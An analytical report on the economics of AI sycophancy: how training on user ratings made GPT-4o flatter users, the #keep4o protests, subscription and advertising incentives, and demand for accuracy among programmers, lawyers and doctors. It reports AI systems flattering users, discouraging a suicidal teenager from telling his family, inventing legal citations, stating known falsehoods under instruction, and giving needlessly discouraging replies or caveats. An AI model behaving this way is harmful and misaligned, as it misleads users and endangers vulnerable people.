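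A company could measure the commercial value of sycophancy by randomly giving subscribers versions of an assistant that differ only in how readily they agree with users, then comparing how many subscribers are still paying a year later. It would also need to track how often they use the assistant, because some would keep paying out of inertia. It should compare people who use it for work with those who use it for personal advice, as the two groups may want different things. Such a trial would take at least a year, whereas a company can collect users' ratings of individual answers within seconds.

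## The GPT-4o update: how user approval shapes an assistant

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and gave users' quick ratings more influence over its training. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. In August OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and some paying customers protested until they got it back. These episodes show that training an assistant on user approval can make it flatter people, and they offer rare evidence of people paying for an assistant's manner.

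### How ratings train a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training behind each ChatGPT update. Engineers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text, and train it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. The model then writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and the engineers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. How the updated model behaves depends on the weight given to each signal.

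OpenAI can use two kinds of user feedback for preference-based training. Users can give a ChatGPT answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and ChatGPT sometimes shows them two answers and asks which is better. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT asked users to make this comparison millions of times a day. OpenAI staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

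People can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so companies usually train a second model to predict their ratings. This can turn a mild preference among users into a strong tendency in the assistant. If users choose the more agreeable of two answers 60% of the time, the second model learns to score agreeable answers higher. The assistant is trained to raise that score, so it may end up giving agreeable answers nearly every time unless another signal counteracts this.

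This can happen even if raters value accuracy more than agreement. For example, a rater might give 3 points for a correct answer if they can tell it is correct, and 1 point for an answer that agrees with them. The table shows the average score of each answer.

| Chance that the rater can tell | Correct but unwelcome | Wrong but agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 33.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
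| 90% | 2.7 | 1.0 |

A rater who cares three times as much about correctness as about agreement will favor the correct answer over a wrong one that agrees with them only if they can tell which is correct more than a third of the time. People can test a spreadsheet formula by trying it, but they usually have no such test for whether they treated their sister unfairly, so raters are most likely to reward agreement on personal and political questions.

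A company can add a signal that checks the facts, but a modest change in how the signals are weighted can reverse what the model learns to do. Suppose an automatic check gives 3 points to correct answers but works on only one question in ten, so it adds 0.3 points on average. Suppose also that raters recognise a correct answer 20% of the time. If their ratings make up 40% of the total reward, the correct answer scores 0.42 and the competing answer 0.40. At 50%, the correct answer scores 0.45 and the competing answer 0.50.

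### The April 2025 update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. It combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of users and more recent data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier. Neither account describes a test that removed one change at a time, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI's teams similarly found that the training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, was based on interviews with more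 than 40 current and former employees.

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour had generally looked good. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI also tried several versions on a small share of its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that a version called HH performed best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. In its own account, OpenAI confirms that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and that it launched the model anyway because the users who tried it had responded well.

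Complaints began at once. When a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI found that the update could also fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and started restoring an earlier version on Monday.

The people who complained were OpenAI's most vocal users, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that most users dislike flattery. Users in the trial, who were probably more typical, had liked HH. They may have liked it for reasons other than flattery, because HH also differed from the earlier version in other ways. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence as well as its personality. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where the assistants differed mainly in how much they agreed with users, extra sycophancy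 did not make people keep the assistant.

OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help because users may tire of constant praise, and some will find out that the advice was wrong. If 20% of people can judge a tax answer on the day they get it and 50% can judge it after hearing from the tax office, a later rating would favour the correct answer in the example above. Waiting would help much less with a family quarrel, where users may never learn the truth.

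Restoring the earlier version did not remove all the flattery. Altman said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI wanted to keep that version's improvements over its predecessors in maths, science and coding. Because users got more ability and more flattery in the same product, we can't tell from its popularity which they wanted.

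The Wall Street Journal's report separates popularity from ability a little better. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on users' choices improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, even though GPT-4o did well with users. Those versions may have become clearer or more pleasant, which would be a real benefit, but users' approval was not evidence that they had become more accurate.

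### Removal, return and retirement

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Users complained under the hashtag #keep4o that the new model was cold, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had wanted more time to switch models for work such as developing creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

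OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had improved the personality of newer models and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic those models are.

The 0.1% figure understates demand. OpenAI expressed it as a share of all users, but only subscribers could choose between models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, 0.1% of whom would be 800,000 people. The true number was probably lower, because fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day than in a given week.

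From September 2025, subscribers who chose GPT-4o did not always get it, because ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Some people who had valued GPT-4o for emotional support may therefore have stopped using it before OpenAI withdrew it.

Payment for GPT-4o is also hard to isolate. Anyone who subscribed in August 2025 just to get it back was paying for that model, but existing subscribers got it back at no extra cost and were also paying for newer models and other features. If OpenAI had charged extra for GPT-4o, say $5 a month, the number of buyers would have shown how much people valued it. The number of subscribers who cancelled after its retirement would also be useful evidence.

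Revenue from GPT-4o's launch is weak evidence that people paid for its personality. Wu cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced the model in May 2024. Customers who paid that day were responding to the announcement, and perhaps to a first try of the model, but had not had time to become attached to it.

### Warmth, familiarity or agreement

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. An AI model sorted them by subject and by the reasons given for keeping GPT-4o. The table covers the 22,879 posts that included a reason. A post could count towards two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

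| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights | 29.3% |
| Lack of an equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public interest and ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

People who post repeatedly under a protest hashtag are not typical customers. But a smaller study suggests that attachment was also important at the start. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Each figure includes the 6% that did both.

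Some of the anger was about losing a choice rather than losing GPT-4o's manner. "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel," one user wrote. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to make claims about users' rights (28% compared with 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. People who want the option of using an old model may rarely use it, which could help explain why the protest was so loud even though only a small share of users still used GPT-4o.

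Familiarity probably contributed too. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other model except perhaps the original, which Wu leaves out of the comparison. People had learned how to get good results from it, and one described using its replacement as "like meeting a new person". OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 on the same day but gave a special explanation only for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's personality may have been unusually attractive, but far more people had also had time to get used to it than to GPT-4.1.

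Many users said they missed the old model's warmth or empathy. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) said it felt "like a friend of my heart". Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested whether newer models were less empathetic. They ran 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm, five times with each of three OpenAI models. Another AI model scored each of the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

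| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

An assistant can evidently sound understanding and still miss that someone is in danger. The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but those in the other two qualities were. In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o's score for detecting the crisis was 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

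Keeman and Keeman conclude that users were wrong about the loss of empathy, but their test can't fully support this. They compared GPT-4o with the smallest GPT-5 model, not the one that replaced it as ChatGPT's default. They also used the versions OpenAI offers to software developers, where the latest dated GPT-4o is from November 2024, so they may not have tested the version people missed. Most scores were near the top of the scale, which makes small differences hard to detect. A ten-message script also can't reproduce a relationship built over months.

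Agreement was not among the six qualities they scored, and it is the hardest of the three motives to identify. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, so some people who called it cold may have been reacting to disagreement, perhaps without knowing it. In the experiments on quarrels, people often described an assistant that took their side as fair or objective. Protesters' own explanations therefore can't rule out a preference for agreement.

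Their reaction to later models provides a hint. OpenAI made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer, and by January 2026 the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2. This fits Sun and Wang's finding that an assistant can be friendly without adopting the user's opinion. But most people use whatever a product offers by default, and some protesters still wanted GPT-4o. Just before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that they objected partly to the newer model's colder personality.

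On balance, the evidence that warmth and familiarity motivate users is stronger than the evidence that agreement does. A trial could separate these motives by varying both warmth and agreement and tracking cancellations. Including GPT-4o would show how much familiarity adds.

### What consumer revenue rewards

A company that sells monthly subscriptions earns more when customers stay longer. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and 5% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400. If a more likeable assistant reduces monthly cancellations to 4%, those averages rise to 25 months and $500. The company earns the extra $100 whether people stay because the assistant is more accurate or because it is more flattering.

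However, a flat fee gives a company little reason to make conversations longer. Every answer costs money to produce, so a subscriber who sends more messages is less profitable unless the habit makes them less likely to cancel. Advertising can make extra messages profitable. If an answer costs 1 cent to produce and brings in 2 cents from advertisers, another 100 messages a month from a free user make the company $1 in profit, while the same 100 from a subscriber who sees no advertisements cost it $1.

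Advertising can still reward accuracy if people return to an assistant because it is reliable. But advertisers mainly pay for attention and sales, and may want the assistant to favour their product over a better one. OpenAI was planning advertising in 2025. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff that the company would delay those plans to focus on improving ChatGPT, according to reports cited by Fortune (2025). The delay suggests that he thought improving the product was more urgent, which is reasonable because OpenAI needs to keep its users in order to sell advertising.

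Usage targets can encourage sycophancy even without advertising. In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, a decision that was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people come back because ChatGPT is useful.

A count of ChatGPT's daily users combines people who return for help with a budget and people who return because it endorses their delusions. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used it more.

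The researchers suggested encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some employees thought the study was too small and badly designed, and OpenAI did not act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe harm to some users (Hill and Valentino-DeVries). Break reminders also make a usage target harder to meet, though the employees' doubts about the evidence may have been sincere.

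In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman had just announced that OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health risks and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Customers could soon choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

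Users have different tastes, so it is sensible to let them choose a tone, and this needn't make the answers less accurate. A "friendly" setting should change how the assistant tells a user that their business plan will fail, but not whether it tells them. The risk is that a company under pressure to increase daily use will judge the settings by how often people return.

### Reputation, lawsuits and company tests

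Public embarrassment stopped the April update quickly, but only because users could share examples of flattery that anyone would recognise as absurd. Sun and Wang found that subtler agreement seems more authentic to users, so concern for reputation discourages clumsy flattery more than it discourages selective answers.

Lawsuits also deal mainly with extreme cases. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before taking his own life. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died.

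OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. These figures give OpenAI a strong legal and moral reason to recognise users in distress, though they don't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. Its newer models recognise distress better. But lawsuits put little pressure on companies to correct everyday sycophancy, because a user who loses $5,000 on a bad idea that ChatGPT praised is much less likely to sue.

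After the April episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users liked the model. A policy like this can stop a release despite strong usage figures, if the tests are good and managers act on the results. AI companies publish some of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

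| Model | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | "Markedly improved" on sycophancy, but slightly more replies that were too discouraging |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Recent Claude models | Less honest under pressure |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Better on emotional reliance in tests for users under 18 |

Anthropic calls the overly discouraging replies "wet blanket" responses, and it is right to measure them alongside sycophancy. Suppose a test asks a model to judge 50 good business plans and 50 bad ones. A model that praises every plan is wrong 50 times, and so is one that criticises every plan. If the test included only the bad plans, the model that criticises everything would get a perfect score even though it can't tell good plans from bad ones.

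The business that builds a product on a model can also push it to say false things, because that business usually writes the model's standing instructions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when those instructions told it to, if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. A company that wanted its app to flatter customers might therefore get the model to do so even if it did not flatter people by default.

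OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports progress on emotional reliance, which covers unhealthy dependence on the assistant. OpenAI introduced a test for this when it updated GPT-5 in October 2025. Dependence and sycophancy can occur together, but an assistant could encourage a teenager to see friends and still agree with everything the teenager says about them. The card also reports that Astra adds fewer unnecessarily judgmental caveats. That is an improvement if the caveats were pointless, but users may also dislike caveats that are justified.

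These results don't show which company's assistant is the least sycophantic, because the companies test their own models, use different tests and mostly compare each new model with their previous ones. Anthropic's broad check of behaviour uses about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, but an AI judge scores them, and Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. OpenAI chose difficult cases for its tests for teenagers, so the scores don't show how often problems occur in ordinary use.

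Preference-based training is also still in use. Anthropic pays crowd workers to choose between answers, among other tasks. Paid raters could have the time and instructions to check facts, which would make them better than hurried users at recognising a correct but unwelcome answer. But they can't easily check advice about a stranger's marriage, and they don't bear the consequences if it is wrong.

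Customers choosing an assistant need an independent party to run the same test on every company's models. Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of the market is a start, but it covered only opening messages about a few kinds of decision. An ordinary subscriber has little reason to pay for a better comparison, but a law firm or hospital that could lose far more than the subscription price from one wrong answer has good reason to run its own.

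## AI sold to professionals who bear the cost of errors

Programmers and lawyers should be among the customers most likely to pay for accuracy, because they lose money when an AI assistant is wrong and often find out sooner than someone who took bad advice about a quarrel. A programmer who releases faulty code has to repair it, and a judge may fine a lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist.

### Why programmers notice errors

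Programmers check code with tests, short programs that run the code on an example and compare the result with the right answer. If code should add 8% sales tax, a test can enter a price of $100 and check that the result is $108. Code that returns $100.08 fails the test within a second. A coding agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, can run the tests itself and correct its mistakes before anyone looks at the work.

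In the earlier example, raters stopped rewarding agreement once they recognised correct answers more than a third of the time. Programmers with good tests recognise them far more often than that. Tests still miss errors that nobody thought to look for, and if an agent writes both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can cause errors in both.

How much a customer should pay for a better model depends on what a failure costs. Anthropic charges by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, a million input tokens cost $2 with the Sonnet 5.5 model, $4 with Opus 5.5 and $10 with Fable 5.1. Output tokens cost five times as much. A task with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens costs $3 with Sonnet, $6 with Opus and $15 with Fable. The success rates in the table are invented. The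 last three columns show the price of one attempt plus the expected cost of failure.

| Model | Price of attempt | Assumed success rate | Total if failure costs $5 | Total if failure costs $60 | Total if failure costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $3 | 70% | $4.50 | $21 | $303 |
| Opus 5.5 | $6 | 85% | $6.75 | $15 | $156 |
| Fable 5.1 | $15 | 95% | $15.25 | $18 | $65 |

The cheapest model is the best choice when a failure costs $5, as it might if nobody relies on the result. The mid-priced model is best when a failure takes an hour of a programmer's time, worth say $60, and the most expensive model is best when a failure costs $1,000.

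### What buyers choose on OpenRouter

Economists can observe these choices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter data with records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and measures each model's "intelligence" by its scores on standard tests.

Programmers mostly used models close to the best available, while people doing role-play and translation mostly used much weaker ones. This is consistent with customers paying for ability where they can see the benefit. Role-play has no correct answer, and cheap models may already translate well enough for most purposes.

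Buyers also turned down large savings. Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet they processed less than 30% of the tokens. Demirer and colleagues infer that the models differ in ways the tests don't measure. Closed models may make fewer mistakes on real work, but they may also be faster, easier to install or made by a company the buyer already trusts.

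The price of matching the best models of 2023 has fallen roughly a thousandfold, but the average price customers paid per token stayed about the same because they moved to better models. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis updated the study for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. In a passage quoted in the German newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, they report that the median intelligence score, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year.

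Most customers still don't buy the best models. Even at the 90th percentile of use, models scored well below the top, and the 2025 study concludes that for many purposes the extra ability doesn't justify the price. One possible reason is that many tasks resemble the case in the table above where failure costs $5.

The researchers also estimated that when one of several companies selling the same model cuts its price by 10%, use of its version rises by slightly more than 10%. Because the model is the same, this estimate shows how readily customers seek a lower price, not what they would pay for fewer errors. *State of AI* (2026), an industry study of OpenRouter data, describes demand as insensitive to price overall. Both findings can be true, because a firm may switch to a cheaper seller of the same model but refuse a cheaper, weaker model. The industry study found that businesses with critical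 tasks pay high prices, while hobbyists look for cheap models.

*How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, presents a pricing model that predicts the same division. Customers who gain little from AI take the cheap open-source option, while those who gain a lot keep paying for premium models. To keep the customers in between, a seller has to cut its prices for them.

Buyers also respond quickly to improvements. In Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), a forerunner of the larger study, demand for improved models settled at its new level within a few weeks. By December 2025, none of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter was more than ten months old. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly took business from older versions, so many customers upgraded without changing supplier.

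OpenRouter is a favourable place to look for demand for accuracy because its customers can change models easily. Fradkin notes that an unusually large share of its traffic comes from programming and role-play apps. Its data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly. Firms on Azure seem to experiment less than the rapid turnover suggests. By mid-2025, about half used more than one model in a month, but most of those sent over 90% of their work to one model.

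### Business and consumer revenue

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The company reported $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of the year, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, and about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months came from its five largest customers (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

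The table compares the main disclosures. Anthropic separates revenue by how customers pay, whereas OpenAI separates businesses from consumers.

| Company and period | Larger source | Smaller source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | Charges for usage, 79% | Subscriptions, 21% |
| OpenAI, start of 2026 | Consumers, about 60% | Businesses, about 40% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | Businesses, over 50% | Consumers, under 50% |

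The Chinese technology publication 极客公园 notes in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* that Anthropic's subscriptions include team and enterprise plans as well as personal ones. Personal subscriptions must therefore supply less than 21% of revenue, though some individuals also pay for usage. Over the 12 months to September, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000, averaging about $2.2 million, and together supplied 74% of revenue. The other 40 million or so customers spent about $230 each on average.

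OpenAI started with a much larger consumer business. Its finance chief told shareholders in August that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, months earlier than the company expected, according to a Chinese summary of a CNBC report (IT之家, 2026, *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务*). In July alone, consumer revenue grew 20% and business revenue grew 32%. Blake (2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*) attributes the growth in business revenue partly to coding agents.

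Popularity with consumers has not been the best guide to AI companies' revenue. Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026 and only 5.4% would use Claude (MediaPost, *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*). Yet Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time*, 2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion. The size of the gap is uncertain because the companies may count sales through cloud services differently.

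Anthropic's enterprise users who don't use its coding agent, Claude Code, spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter, while the top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much. This is the best evidence in the AI market that selling to people who use AI for work can earn more than appealing to the largest audience. It is weaker evidence that these customers are paying for accuracy, because most of the difference probably reflects volume. An agent that reads thousands of files uses far more tokens than a request for help with an email, and customers pay for its failed attempts as well as its successful ones.

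Businesses also pay for speed. Sacra's main example of savings in professional work is an insurance process that the consulting firm PwC cut from 10 weeks to 10 days. A customer would pay well for that even if the new process were no more accurate.

Changes in revenue when a company's models fall behind are more informative. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*), partly because Anthropic retires old models and makes new ones the default. Its quarterly growth also slowed from 144% to 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' in practical use.

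Price cuts explain only a little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that they reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and adding this back raises growth only to 52%. Such rapid growth was bound to slow eventually, and some businesses may use less AI over the summer. Mowshowitz also mentions customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data. A comparison of individual customers would be more convincing, especially if it showed that those whose tests failed more often were also more likely to leave.

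Customers can also leave for reasons unrelated to quality. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

### Legal research

Lawyers have strong reasons to want accuracy but need longer to check it. They can look up whether a cited case exists in a minute, but they have to read it to confirm that it supports their argument. They may never learn whether a different argument would have won, especially if the dispute settles.

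Paid legal tools are meant to reduce this work by searching a database of real cases before they answer. In 2024 Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested the leading ones on more than 200 questions, many of them deliberately difficult. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The rate was 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's research assistant and 43% for GPT-4, a general model with no legal database. The specialised tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but some of their sellers had advertised them as free of hallucinations.

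Those products are now out of date. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three newer legal tools and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on 200 research questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. ChatGPT was slightly behind the specialised tools, so a law firm that buys a much more expensive specialised tool may be paying for its database, security or links to other software. Westlaw and Lexis did not take part, so the test doesn't show how much they have improved.

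The need to check citations limits how much a more accurate tool is worth to a lawyer. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each takes six minutes to check, and replacing a bad one takes half an hour. If 20% of the citations are bad, the work takes four hours. Cutting the error rate to 5% reduces that to two and a half hours, but checking still takes two of those hours, and will until the lawyer trusts the tool enough to stop checking.

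Lawyers who file AI output without checking it can be fined. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT's answer was yes. By late 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred decisions from around the world in which courts dealt with material invented by AI.

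Lawyers bear these penalties, not the companies that built the models, so lawyers have a reason to pay for reliable tools or to check more carefully. But judges can punish only the errors that they or opposing lawyers notice. They can easily expose an invented case, but they may never notice that an assistant left out an unfavourable precedent, particularly if the other side uses the same assistant.

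### Clinical tools and their advertisers

Doctors get even less feedback. They may never discover that they prescribed the wrong drug, while a programmer can discover a mistake in seconds. Suppose 90% of patients recover on the right drug and 80% on the wrong one. If a doctor follows bad advice for ten patients, on average one more of them will fail to recover. The doctor would need about 200 patients on each drug to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

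OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions with references to medical research and is free to verified American health professionals. Doctors have adopted it quickly, which suggests they find it useful, but it earns most of its money from advertising. The advertisers are largely companies that sell drugs and medical products and want to reach doctors as they decide on a treatment.

As with other assistants, a medical tool funded by advertising can still have a reason to be accurate if doctors leave tools they don't trust. That incentive is stronger for errors doctors recognise, such as a wrong dose of a familiar drug, than for errors about an unfamiliar disease, where they most need help and are least able to judge the answer. An advertiser may also benefit when an answer gives too much weight to the advertiser's own trial, even if every reference is genuine.

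UpToDate, an older medical reference written and reviewed by doctors, is better evidence of demand for accuracy because hospitals and individual doctors pay for subscriptions. Hospitals have to treat complications and may face lawsuits, so they have more reason than advertisers to care whether the advice is right. But they also buy UpToDate because it saves time and their staff already know it.

Companies that make general assistants also have to choose who should pay. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT, and Anthropic responded with a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep them out of Claude. Anthropic evidently thought the promise would attract customers, who may value independent advice or find advertisements annoying.

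### Who pays when the AI is wrong

A seller that promised to pay for its product's mistakes would have a direct financial reason to make it accurate. AI companies have mostly avoided making that promise. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for individual users limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Microsoft and other companies have offered to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their AI produces, but those offers don't cover the cost of a wrong answer.

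The cost therefore usually falls on whoever uses the AI to serve someone else. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The damages were only about C$650, but an airline has good reason to want a better chatbot if its current one gives thousands of customers the same wrong answer.

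Consultants also take on this risk. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. In October 2025, it agreed to refund part of the A$440,000 that the Australian government had paid for a report it had prepared partly with AI. The report contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Refunds give firms a reason to be accurate only if someone checks their work, and in this case an outside academic noticed the errors after the government had accepted and published the report.

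Some companies charge by results. In 2025 the software company Intercom charged 99 cents for each customer query that its AI agent resolved, and nothing for the rest. This price was only partly tied to accuracy, because Intercom also counted a query as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help, which would include customers who believed a wrong answer.

Insurance could put a clearer price on errors. Suppose a company's chatbot has 100,000 conversations a year, and one in 1,000 leads to a mistake costing $500. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so an insurer would charge somewhat more than that. A chatbot that made half as many of these mistakes would save about $25,000 a year in premiums, which a buyer could compare with its higher price.

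In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer a policy that pays for losses from AI errors if the system performs worse than it did when the insurers assessed it. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, the policy might pay. If it stayed at 95%, the customer would bear the losses from its mistakes.

Other insurers have been more cautious, and several American ones asked regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers can cover car accidents because most drivers don't crash on the same day. But if thousands of companies rely on the same model, a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that liabilities from a catastrophe could exceed its insurance coverage.

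### When capability is not enough

Most of the evidence that businesses pay for better AI concerns its ability to complete tasks rather than its candour. A candid assistant tells users when it is unsure, when it has finished only part of the work and when their plan is bad. According to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, Anthropic listed confident wrong answers among the reasons a business might hesitate to buy Claude.

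An assistant that marks its doubtful answers can be more useful than one that is a few points more accurate. Suppose one assistant gets 90 out of 100 answers right and marks 15 as doubtful, including eight of its ten mistakes. A lawyer who checks those 15 is left with two errors. Another assistant gets 95 right but expresses the same confidence in every answer. If the lawyer checks 15 of its answers at random, about four errors remain. The first assistant is therefore safer for a lawyer who only has time to check 15 answers, although the second would score higher in most published comparisons.

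Customers can't assume that a more expensive model is more candid. Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much as Opus 5.5 and uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, which was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models in Anthropic's own tests. Fable has different safeguards, so the finding may not fully apply to it. Fable's price reflects its abilities, and the OpenRouter studies can't separate candour from ability.

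Programming is also unusual because the people who can judge the product often influence the purchase. Anthropic told investors that Claude had spread largely through developers and other professionals who started using it and then persuaded their employers to buy it. In other departments, a senior manager may choose an assistant for staff without consulting them, and judge it by its price or by how many of them log in.

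A manager may also prefer analysis that supports a decision already made, like the managers who shut down prediction markets that forecast trouble. Suppose a head of marketing asks an assistant whether last year's campaign increased sales. A favourable report would help protect the department's budget. The company would benefit from an honest answer, but the head of marketing, who reads the report and renews the subscription, might not.

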